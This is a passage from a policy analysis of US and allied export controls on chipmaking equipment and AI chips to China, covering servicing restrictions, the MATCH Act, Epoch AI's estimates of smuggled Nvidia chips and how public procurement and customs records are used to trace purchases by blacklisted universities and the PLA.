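Chipmaking machines depend on their makers for servicing, so governments can still exert control after a machine is sold. The American licence requirement for supporting advanced Chinese factories also covers servicing. The Netherlands and Japan have no equally broad restriction, so a factory that loses its American engineers may still be able to have its Dutch and Japanese machines serviced.

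ASML has a repair centre in Beijing. In 2023 and 2024 it applied for American licences to send items to SwaySure and SiEn, two Huawei-linked factories, and to its own repair subsidiaries in China. BIS had approved none of the relevant applications that the committee saw. The factories may still have received service, because ASML does not generally need American approval to send parts from the Netherlands.

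A full servicing ban would probably reduce a factory's output gradually. The factory could use stored spare parts, take parts from other machines or hire independent engineers. It would have the most trouble with complicated machines such as ASML's, because few outsiders have the skills or parts to service them. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls the servicing restriction a critical part of a bill now before Congress, since it could affect machines delivered before export controls could block them.

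### Controls on factories or on the whole country

A control on named factories lets the rest of China's chip industry keep buying equipment to make chips for cars, appliances and other ordinary products. It costs suppliers less revenue and is easier for allies to accept. But it requires governments to know which factories make advanced chips, who controls them and whether a machine stays where its maker installed it, and BIS has limited staff for this work.

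Countrywide controls remove most of these questions. If no factory in China may buy a particular machine, a supplier does not have to decide whether SwaySure is working for Huawei. The United States already has countrywide controls on more than three dozen types of equipment used only for advanced chips, but they do not cover many machines that can be used for both older and advanced chips.

Controls that bind only American suppliers create another gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the three American companies cut their sales to Chinese companies already on a US restricted list by 56%, to $786 million. ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to these companies more than tripled, to about $4.2 billion. (Some of the lists restrict investment or identify military links without controlling exports.) ASML has little American competition in lithography, but Tokyo Electron competes directly with Lam and Applied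 Materials, so some of the orders the American companies gave up may have gone to Japan.

The Dutch restrictions of 2023 are decent evidence that countrywide controls work on the machines they cover, since Chinese orders for two of the models fell to zero. The buyers turned to the best model still available, though, so it matters which machines are covered. A countrywide ban on all immersion machines would prevent that switch, but it would also affect factories that really do make older chips.

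### The MATCH Act

Congress is considering a ban of this kind in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), an April bill known as the MATCH Act. As introduced, it would require U.S. officials to identify the equipment and factories to control within 60 days, then press allied governments to adopt matching rules. If the allies had not done so within 150 days, the United States would impose the controls on their exports. It could do this by claiming authority over any machine containing American technology, or by restricting the American parts that foreign suppliers need.

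The bill combines both approaches. According to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, it would ban sales and servicing throughout China of "chokepoint" equipment that the country cannot make itself. It would also cover every factory run by CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and the memory maker YMTC. Covering Hua Hong's factories would include Huali's, so no one would have to prove what Huali's machines were making.

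The delay for diplomacy would give Chinese factories time to stockpile machines before the ban. Officials could extend the 150 days by another 90, for a total of about eight months. The bill requires officials to explain how they have tried to prevent stockpiling.

The AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April. By then, its sponsors had already begun making concessions. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reported that a later version was narrower but kept the countrywide restriction on ASML's immersion machines. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that the amendment eased the rules for one type of etching machine but kept the five Chinese companies and the 150-day deadline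 in the bill.

On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes the MATCH Act. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote that week. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told them that this version was softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced machines that China can buy now. The Senate must also pass the bill, and the president must sign it, before it becomes law.

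The Dutch government has strongly opposed the MATCH Act, mainly because it believes the Netherlands should decide what Dutch companies may export. Its prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the trade minister, Sjoerdsma, was going to Washington to try to stop the bill, and that the EU's trade commissioner also wanted allies to agree on controls through consultation.

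Less is on record about the Japanese government's view of the bill. Japan has adopted countrywide controls on some advanced equipment but has not matched the broader American restrictions on listed companies. Japan has a commercial reason to resist the bill, since Tokyo Electron relied on China even more than ASML did in 2024, and the bill could also affect Canon and Nikon.

Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales could be at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). China has provided about a fifth of the company's revenue this year. ASML argues that a blockade would speed up China's development of its own machines, according to *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site 快科技.

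The House Select Committee on the CCP replies that Beijing is already spending as much on chipmaking equipment as its companies can absorb. That answers only part of ASML's argument, because a Chinese equipment maker also needs customers who will use its early, unreliable machines and help improve them. Factories have little reason to do this if they can buy from ASML, but may have to if they can't.

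The risk that a ban will help Chinese toolmakers depends on the type of machine. They increased their share of China's equipment market from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023, mostly outside lithography, so a ban on etching or deposition machines might soon help them win more orders. They were much further behind in lithography. China's 2015 plan called for domestic immersion lithography machines by 2025, but SMIC was still testing a prototype when the committee reported in October 2025.

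## How many chips get through, and does it matter?

Researchers can only estimate how many AI chips smugglers bring into China, using cases that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered and what sellers in China advertise. In the most detailed estimate, from April 2026, Epoch AI put the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with 90% confidence that it was between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

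An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, measured in 8-bit operations per second. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents and an older A100 as about a third of one. The estimate covers only hardware that entered China, so it leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Epoch AI reasons that every smuggled chip has to be diverted from a legitimate supply chain and then sold in China, so it estimates the total twice, once from diversions and once from sales.

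### Counting diverted chips

The first method starts with a list of alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025, drawn from indictments and press investigations. The list leaves out attempts known to have failed. It totals about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents.

Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of this total. Epoch AI puts the Super Micro case at about 141,000 H100-equivalents and the Megaspeed case at about 111,000. The Hao Global case, in which the main defendant has admitted guilt, adds fewer than 1,800, so the total depends mostly on unproven claims.

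The Megaspeed figure is the weaker of the two because it is the difference between two counts. According to the reporting that Epoch AI used, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, and Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI lists the other 50,000 as possibly diverted and models the number that reached China as anywhere from none to all of them. For Super Micro, it assumes between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China. It also reduces its overall estimate by about 20% to allow for false or exaggerated allegations.

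The last step is to allow for smuggling that nobody has discovered. A simplified version of the calculation looks like this:

estimated total = alleged computing power × share that reached China ÷ detection rate

If half of the alleged 282,000 H100-equivalents reached China, which is roughly what Epoch AI's assumptions imply, that is 141,000. If investigators and reporters have found a quarter of all smuggling, the total is four times as large, or 564,000.

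| Share of smuggling detected | Estimated total, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 80% | 176,000 |
| 25% | 564,000 |
| 10% | 1,410,000 |

Epoch AI's own model draws a random value for each uncertain number, calculates a total, and repeats this many times. For the diversion method, the median is about 530,000 and the 90% interval is 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the simple version comes fairly close.

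The detection rate affects the total most because it is so uncertain. Lowering it from 80% to 10% multiplies the total by eight, while raising the share that reached China from a third to three-quarters, also a wide range, only slightly more than doubles it. Because the calculation divides by the detection rate, the same drop adds more chips when the rate is low. In the example, a drop from 80% to 70% adds about 25,000 H100-equivalents, while a drop from 20% to 10% adds 705,000.

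Epoch AI's median estimate of the detection rate, about 25%, draws on estimates for other crimes rather than on direct measurement. Those estimates are about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. Epoch AI expects a higher rate for chип smuggling than for drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments. The comparison with tax evasion is reasonable, but tax authorities can audit a random sample of taxpayers to learn what they usually miss, and nobody has done this with buyers of AI chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit trade, says its own findings almost certainly understate diversion, but it does not say by how much.

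Epoch AI also gives two ranges for the detection rate. The main text gives 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, and a footnote gives 10% to 60%, with a median of 24.5%. The choice of range mostly affects the low end of the example's estimate, which is 176,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 235,000 at 60%. The middle estimate hardly changes.

A bigger problem may be using one detection rate for schemes of every size. In the middle example, undetected smuggling is 423,000 H100-equivalents, three times the alleged Super Micro scheme or about 240 times the Hao Global one. Huge schemes are probably easier to notice than small ones. If investigators have already found most of the huge ones, multiplying them by four overstates the total. But there could still be hundreds of small schemes, which the second method is better at counting.

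### Counting sellers in China

The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by how many chips each sells. Newspaper reporters who looked for sellers in 2024 found between 70 and 100. One seller told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000.

For 2024, Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Mid-range values of about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each give a total of 120,000 chips. The low values give fewer than 8,000, and the high values give 1.8 million. For April to July 2025, when the United States was blocking H20 sales, Epoch AI raised the upper limit to an annual rate of 40,000 chips per seller. One seller, Gate of the Era, had reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips in that period.

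Some buyers arrange their own imports instead of buying from these sellers. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through the visible market and scales up its result to cover the rest. This method gives a final estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Sellers' claims are poor evidence of quantity. A dealer may exaggerate, several dealers may advertise the same wholesaler's stock, and a chip sold twice inside China can be counted twice. This method is useful mainly because its errors differ from those of the first method.

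Epoch AI then averages the two results, giving more weight to the diversion cases. The combined estimate is 660,000, closer to 700,000 than to the diversion-based 530,000 despite that weighting, because both methods occasionally produce enormous totals. Averaging one of these with an ordinary result from the other method still gives a high number, and no equally extreme low result can offset it, since a total cannot fall below zero.

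Averaging also narrows the interval. The blend's lower limit of 290,000 is above the lower limits of both methods. The narrower interval is justified only if the two methods tend to be wrong in different ways, but they share some evidence, including five of the press cases. The published interval is therefore probably somewhat too narrow.

### Do other estimates confirm it?

An earlier estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gave a median of 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The paper modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers. In the other, real cloud companies buy large numbers directly from server builders or chip companies and send some of them on to China.

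The CNAS report also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims about their stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. The report calls this data patchy and probably unreliable.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrives at 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% range of about 194,000 to 1.3 million. Its author, Aqib Zakaria, took the CNAS figure for 2024, counted each chip as one H100, and ran a similar simulation for 2025. The 2025 median was 240,000 until the Super Micro indictment, which raised it to 312,000. (Epoch AI dates Zakaria's estimate to April 2025, but it must be from after the March 2026 indictment.)

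Epoch AI's median estimates are 159,000 for 2024 and 480,000 for 2025. Its 2025 estimate is higher than ChinaTalk's partly because Epoch AI assumes that about half of that year's smuggled chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell line. The two estimates are closer when measured in number of chips instead of computing power.

The three estimates share sources, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. ChinaTalk's figure for 2024 is the CNAS figure. Epoch AI took much of its seller model from CNAS, including the range for 2024 sellers and the usual range for sales per seller. Both later estimates rely on the Super Micro indictment and the same newspaper investigations. Epoch AI's list of diversion cases is the most independent part, but the estimate based on it depends on a detection rate that hasn't been measured.

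Customs data provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a list of its research, reports a September 2026 finding that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the difference of about $3 billion consisted of servers like those in the Super Micro case, it would represent roughly 170,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents. That could fit a total of several hundred thousand, although a mismatch in customs records does not prove smuggling.

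### Did Epoch AI count Megaspeed's chips twice?

The December 2026 indictment linked Super Micro's co-founder, Wally Liaw, to orders for Megaspeed. Epoch AI had treated Megaspeed and Company-1, Super Micro's unnamed buyer in Southeast Asia, as separate companies with separate chips. If the chips were the same, Epoch AI would have counted them twice, and its alleged total would be much too high.

The companies are probably different. Epoch AI noted reports that Megaspeed bought directly from Nvidia and from another server builder, Aivres. Bloomberg later identified Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok company involved in Thailand's national AI effort, according to The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026). Bloomberg's unnamed sources said Alibaba was one of the final customers. Quartz (2026) reported that Alibaba denied any business relationship with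 OBON or Super Micro, and that US authorities had not publicly accused OBON or Alibaba of wrongdoing.

In the new indictment, prosecutors allege that Sam Shao, Liaw and Steven Chang conspired to divert more than $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). That total could include servers meant for Megaspeed, so some overlap is still possible. The Justice Department was repeating the figure from its March case, according to Second Order by TKN's *Prosecutors allege $2.5 billion of servers. The loss is unbooked* (2026), so it is not a second $2.5 billion.

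Epoch AI would have counted a chip twice only if it was in a server that Super Micro sold to Company-1 and that Megaspeed then imported and Nvidia could not find. The published accounts describe only one specific Megaspeed order, the one for more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company. At eight chips per server, 1,000 servers would contain 8,000 chips. Even if all were B200s, they would equal 20,000 H100s, or 7% of the alleged total. It is also unclear whether the servers were delivered.

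In the worst case, every missing Megaspeed chip is also a Company-1 chip. Counting each chip only once would then cut the alleged total from 282,000 to 171,000 and the middle result in the worked example from 564,000 to 342,000. The published accounts of the indictment do not suggest an overlap that large. The charges make it more plausible that at least some of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China, so they give little reason to lower Epoch AI's estimate.

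Epoch AI had listed no revision of the estimate by mid-November 2026, before prosecutors unsealed the new charges. Better evidence may arrive soon. In November, Megaspeed announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The same article mentions charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. Nvidia has delayed its quarterly report while it examines possible export-control violations, and Second Order by TKN notes that the company is re-evaluating certain shipments in Taiwan. If auditors find Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips outside China, Epoch AI will have to remove the second-largest case from its estimate.

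### How much of China's computing power is smuggled?

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers legally imported about 460,000 H100-equivalents and that Chinese companies produced another 904,000. If smugglers added 660,000, they supplied about a third of the computing power inside China, which matches Epoch AI's calculation. The share would be about 18% at the low end of Epoch AI's interval and about 54% at the high end.

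These shares probably overstate how much of China's capacity to run finished models comes from smuggling. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which have fast memory but relatively little processing power. They count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk argues that an H20 may be better than an H100 at running models. CNAS's median estimate for 2024 was that smuggled chips made up 10% of the capacity China acquired for training models and 6% of the capacity it acquired for running them.

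ChinaTalk also compared its total with a colleague's separate estimate of how much computing power China would need to train and run its models. Both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies use abroad. This gives some support to the total but is weak evidence for the smuggling estimate, which makes up only about a sixth of it. Zakaria's smuggling estimate could be off by half, and the two totals would still roughly agree.

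Smuggling looks much smaller on a world scale. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provided about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, roughly as much as the American company xAI had at the time. Epoch AI also estimates that since 2022, about 72% of new AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If the Chinese figure includes smuggled chips and they make up a third of it, China would have had about 7% without them, and the United States would be far ahead either way.

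Sophgo's orders from TSMC may have given China more computing power than all chip smuggling, including smuggling that went undetected. Huawei could make a million Ascend 910C processors from those orders, equivalent to about 770,000 H100s at ChinaTalk's conversion rate. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is equivalent to 660,000 H100s.

How much this matters depends on what the controls are for. A few hundred thousand chips do not threaten the overall American lead, but they are a large addition for Chinese AI companies that are short of computing power. If the aim is to keep chips from the Chinese military, the total is a poor measure, because a military laboratory might need only a few hundred. Prosecutors' claim that some of Megaspeed's customers had military ties would then matter more than whether the total is 400,000 or 800,000.

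### Can smuggled chips do useful work?

Nvidia has argued that smuggled chips are not very useful. In July 2025 it told the Financial Times that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition", according to *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. Nvidia does not support or repair such systems. In a large training cluster, thousands of chips have to work together for weeks, and a fault in one server can hold up the others.

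Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, and sales in China passed $1 billion in three months of 2025. Companies would be unlikely to keep paying such prices for chips they could not use. One smuggler's $120 million order was reportedly so large that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation. Epoch AI counts the order's 2,400 chips as diverted.

The lack of support probably reduces what China gets from these chips, though nobody has measured by how much. According to ChinaTalk, it is an open question how easily engineers from outside Nvidia can repair the hardware. The problem should be worst for large training clusters. A company that only wants to run a finished model can often do so on a single eight-chip server, and if one server breaks, the others keep working. The figure of 660,000 H100-equivalents measures what the chips could do when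 new and working, so the useful total is lower.

### Would stopping smuggling help Huawei?

The objection that limiting remote access would send business to Huawei also applies to curbing smuggling, since smuggled Nvidia chips compete with Huawei's for the same customers.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, replies that Huawei cannot make enough chips to benefit much. Even if Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, which the think tank considers very optimistic, its output would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's total computing power to 2%. This counters the fear that Huawei will soon match Nvidia, but the controls could still be making Huawei grow faster than it otherwise would, even as it falls behind.

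Here too, the better reply is that Huawei is short of supplies. ChinaTalk estimates that all the Ascend 910B and 910C processors China has acquired amount to about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei would have had to nearly double its production to replace the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled.

SemiAnalysis was more optimistic about SMIC. While Huawei was still using up its TSMC dies, the firm forecast that SMIC would soon have enough capacity to stop being the bottleneck. It calculated that Huawei would need at most 20,000 wafers a month, less than half of a conservative estimate of SMIC's advanced capacity.

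That leaves high-bandwidth memory as a major constraint. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. While the shortage lasts, extra orders would mostly make Huawei's customers wait longer. The argument that enforcement helps Huawei will become much stronger if CXMT or another Chinese company learns to mass-produce this memory.

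## What can analysts learn from public records?

Estimates of smuggling rest on a few cases partly because sellers, banks and customs services hold the best evidence, and most researchers cannot make them share it. Researchers can still use records that are public or for sale, and some of these are surprisingly detailed. For example, Chinese universities on the US Entity List have published the model and price of the Nvidia chips they bought.

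*Covert Compute*, which C4ADS published in September 2026, combines three kinds of record. The group used Chinese government documents to identify 56 restricted Nvidia chips bought by universities and research institutes. It found 50 shipments of restricted chips to Hong Kong and China, worth about $13.4 million, in Southeast Asian trade data. It also used corporate data to look for the owners of Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of a current American criminal case. The findings on purchases and shipments are fairly solid, but the quantities are small. The ownership finding is much less certain, though it concerns billions of dollars' worth of hardware.

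Analysts mainly use eight kinds of source:

| Source | Who publishes or sells it | Usual delay | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement notices | Chinese universities, agencies and military units | Days | Treating a request as a delivery |
| Shipment-level customs records | Some governments, and companies that resell the data | Weeks or months | Missing goods with false labels |
| National trade statistics | Customs and statistics agencies | One or two months | Treating every gap as smuggling |
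| Company registries | Governments and resellers | Days to a year | Treating the registered owner as the real one |
| Court files | Courts and prosecutors | Often more than a year | Treating an allegation as a fact |
| Online sales listings | The sellers themselves | None | Believing the seller's stock claims |
| Satellite images | Commercial satellite companies | Days | Guessing what is inside a building |
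| Chip teardowns | Specialist laboratories | Months after the chip goes on sale | Generalising from one sample |

### The 56 chips

A Chinese public body that wants to buy a server normally publishes a tender describing what it needs, and later an award notice naming the winning supplier and the price. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a fact sheet on university purchases, covers contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. The 56 chips in these contracts cost 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million), or about 213,000 yuan each. The buyers were in Beijing, Shanghai, Xiamen, Kunming, Changchun and Nanjing.

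These chips can be hard to find in contract records because buyers often included them in large orders for many products, and the contract's title may not mention Nvidia. The sellers were often regional companies with no established licence to sell Nvidia products. In one awarded contract, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, bought four Nvidia A100s for a "communications management platform". The supplier belonged to Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-linked technology conglomerate, and was not an authorised Nvidia distributor when C4ADS checked in June 2026.

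That is the clearest of the four examples in the fact sheet. Shanghai Maritime University's document was a tender, not yet awarded, for two A800s and ten gaming cards. Peking University's health science centre bought restricted networking equipment and a Huawei server. Minzu University bought a facial recognition server, but the fact sheet does not identify a chip in it. C4ADS may have good evidence for all 56 chips, and it offers the underlying documents on request, but these examples alone support a far lower number.

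A tender is evidence that someone wanted a chip. An award is stronger evidence that they obtained it, because a named supplier has agreed to provide it at a certain price. Proof of delivery would be something like a signed acceptance report listing serial numbers, which Nvidia could compare with its own sales records. Without such a report, analysts can't rule out that the supplier failed to deliver or substituted another product.

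Even a delivered chip may not have been smuggled. Selling A100s to most Chinese customers was legal before October 2022, so the institute's four could have come from old stock or a used server. Reselling them might still have required an American licence, but doing so without one would be a different offence from bringing new chips into China. C4ADS also states that the universities used their academic status to justify imports and obscured ties to military and intelligence bodies. A contract can show the purpose a buyer stated, but analysts need separate evidence that the buyer intended to hide something else.

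### Blacklisted universities

Purchases of the H200 are better evidence than purchases of the A100, because the H200 has never been freely exportable to China. *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan, about $123,000. The procurement record, dated 21 October 2026, was on the university's own website. The university does research related to military aircraft, missiles and satellites, and the United States put it on the Entity List in 2001. The supplier was a little-known company, Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology.

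By October the United States had licensed some H200 sales to China, so these two chips could have entered the country legally. But the new policy did not lift the restrictions on Entity List organisations, and BIS normally denies applications to export to them. If the university received genuine H200s, somebody very probably broke American rules, either by smuggling the chips or by reselling licensed ones to a forbidden buyer. The notice does not show which happened, or whether Shaanxi Bosuan knew.

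The same university also rented computing power under five contracts this year. In January its cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month contracts, each for a server with eight H200s, to fine-tune AI models and train them by reinforcement learning. On 24 February a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had yet to sell any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). So if the rented servers were in China in January, their chips had not come from sales under the new policy. But the contracts gave little information about where the servers were. If they were in Malaysia, the university may have been using the remote-access gap that BIS closed in November.

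The prices suggest these were real commercial deals. Eight chips for seven months comes to about 41,000 chip-hours, so the university paid nearly 11 yuan per chip-hour. Another notice offered the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences access to H800s, a somewhat weaker chip, for 10 yuan per chip-hour. The comparison is rough, but a fake or mistaken contract would be unlikely to match the market price so closely.

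Renting also makes a count of purchased chips misleading. A researcher who counted only purchases at Northwestern Polytechnical would find two chips, but the five rental contracts covered at least 56, which is also the number C4ADS found in purchases across the country. Each seven-month contract for eight H200s cost about as much as buying one H200.

Baptista reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese university bought chips despite U.S. blacklist* (2026), a fuller copy of the same Reuters report, adds that Beihang University, which works closely with China's aerospace and defence industries, bought four A800s in April for 489,000 yuan. CNN counted at least six blacklisted universities that had reported buying restricted Nvidia chips in recent years, according to Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026). Two of them, both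 known for military ties, had done so in the previous few months.

A purchase by a university that does military research is not necessarily a military purchase. Northwestern Polytechnical's two H200s were for its management school. In April another of its institutes rented at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow, which could help design a missile, a bridge or a civilian aircraft. Because the university is on the Entity List, export restrictions apply to the whole institution, and investigators don't have to prove what a particular chip was used for.

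### What the Chinese military asks for

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, also publishes requests for bids. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines more than 9,000 of the PLA's AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. The researchers used keyword searches and a language model to pick these out of a larger collection. They then had a language model translate them and read a large subset, checking the original Chinese.

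The PLA seems to publish these requests because it wants bids from commercial companies that have not worked for it before. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments more than major weapons programmes. The collection contains no classified documents, so it probably overrepresents the work the PLA is willing to advertise.

*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 follow-up by McFaul and Bresnick, describes hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to help model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, using a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters and a smaller one from Alibaba. At 16 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits in the memory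 of two H100s. Sixteen chips could therefore run several copies, so a small order can be enough for serious work.

In July 2024, another PLA unit asked to rent 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer and required the supplier to be able to provide Nvidia V100s or A100s.

Jensen Huang has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of security concerns. The requests are good evidence that parts of the PLA want these chips anyway, but they do not show that the PLA relies on them. McFaul and Bresnick say that they cannot measure the scale of use from their documents. Many of the requests they collected require domestic technology instead.

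WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, has also tried to trace the suppliers. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) uses more than 3,800 military and government procurement records to map a network of 374 companies and institutions, including PLA units, defence universities, state-owned companies and shell companies. PLA units and academies asked for specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and nearly half of these requests were for A100s or A800s, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*.

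Not all of the 540 requests were violations, because the count starts more than three years before the October 2022 controls. CSET's *Silicon Twist*, a study from before those controls, found 97 AI chips sold to the Chinese military and concluded that likely none of them had needed a licence. Some requests also did not name the chip model. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls* notes that WireScreen identified some models from technical specifications. This is reasonable if a tender copies the A100's memory size and bandwidth exactly, but a looser description could fit several products.

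Researchers also define a military buyer in different ways. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* counts a contract if the purchaser is on the Entity List, belongs to a sanctioned defence contractor, or has had its name removed from the official record. A removed name usually indicates a sensitive state body, but not necessarily a military one. The magazine leaves out universities that do defence work but are not on the Entity List. C4ADS goes further and flags Shanghai Maritime University because the university has supplied a design institute that a state shipbuilder ultimately owns, which is a thin link. Adding up "military-linked" purchases from different reports therefore mixes very different buyers.

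None of this work has found American companies supplying the PLA directly. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) describes third-party distributors as the likely source. The procurement records support this because they name Chinese suppliers, but they usually don't show how those suppliers got the chips. Analysts need trade data to find that out.

### The 50 shipments

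A shipment-level customs record covers a single consignment and may give the exporter, importer, date, declared value, product code and a short description of the goods. Data companies collect these records from countries where they are available and sell subscriptions. Coverage is incomplete. For example, the United States publishes many details of sea cargo but not air cargo, and AI servers often travel by air. Taiwan's customs service has detailed records that the public cannot see.

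The 50 shipments in *Covert Compute* went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Each was worth about $268,000 on average, roughly the price of one eight-chip server. At the $23,000 per chip that Alan Hao Hsu paid Lenovo, all 50 together would contain fewer than 600 chips, compared with estimates of several hundred thousand smuggled chips.

C4ADS counts only chips that the documents or trade data explicitly mention. This makes the count easier to defend, but the method finds exporters who described their goods accurately and would have missed the Nvidia chips that smugglers in New York allegedly declared as "adapters". Company-1's servers allegedly left Southeast Asia in unmarked boxes, and nobody knows how the customs papers described them. Analysts can therefore learn little from the 50 shipments about the routes that careful smugglers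 use.

An accurate customs record is strong evidence that a particular company sent a particular product to Hong Kong on a certain date, but it does not by itself prove that the shipment was diverted. The exporter might have had a licence, or the package might have been a faulty board going back for repair, though repeated shipments between the same two companies would make a repair less likely. A800s and H800s also did not need a licence for most Chinese customers until October 2023. An investigator would check the date against the rules in force, ask BIS about licences, and look for the original sale to the Vietnamese, Indian or Malaysian company.

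### A gap between Malaysian and Chinese trade figures

National trade statistics add up all declared shipments, so they cover far more goods but don't identify the companies. Researchers can compare the exports one country reports with the imports its partner reports. In Epoch AI's comparison of server trade for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion in imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion in exports to China.

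Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction. A company taking restricted servers out of Malaysia has a reason to hide that they are going to China. The importer has less reason to lie to Chinese customs, because bringing the servers in does not break China's export-control rules. But a gap like this can also arise when exporters and importers both report truthfully.

Part of the difference comes from valuation. Countries usually include international freight and insurance in the value of imports but not exports. Adding a generous 10% for these charges to Malaysia's $0.6 billion figure explains only $60 million of the difference.

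Timing explains little more of the gap. Servers that left Malaysia in December 2023 and arrived in January 2024 would be in China's total but not in Malaysia's. China imported about $158 million of these servers in an average month, so a one-month delay might account for roughly that much. Servers that left in December 2025 and arrived the next month would offset some of that. Valuation and timing together leave about $3 billion unexplained.

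Re-exports could account for all of the rest. Customs services generally record imports by the country where the goods were made, but exports by the last destination the exporter knows. Suppose a factory in Malaysia sells a server to a distributor in Hong Kong, which sells it to a customer in Shenzhen. Malaysia and China would both record the trade correctly, Malaysia as an export to Hong Kong and China as an import from Malaysia. A researcher can look for this in Malaysia's server exports to Hong Kong and Singapore and in Hong Kong's re-exports of Malaysian goods to China. If these come to only a few hundred million dollars, re-exports cannot explain the gap.

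The two countries may also classify the goods differently. One customs officer might classify a server missing some of its memory or storage as a computer, while another might classify it as computer parts. Adding up all the relevant computer and parts codes on each side before comparing the totals would reduce this problem, but it would also bring in many ordinary products. The China-Global South Project reports that Vietnam imported nearly $15 billion of "computers, electronic products and components" from Taiwan in January–August 2025. All 50 of C4ADS's shipments together would amount to less than 0.1% of that.

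Analysts can also use the average price per machine to judge whether a shipment is mostly AI servers. Hsu paid about $180,000 for each eight-chip baseboard, so a complete H100 server should cost more than that. If $3 billion bought about 16,000 servers, most would probably be AI servers. At 300,000 machines, the average price would be $10,000 and most would be ordinary computers.

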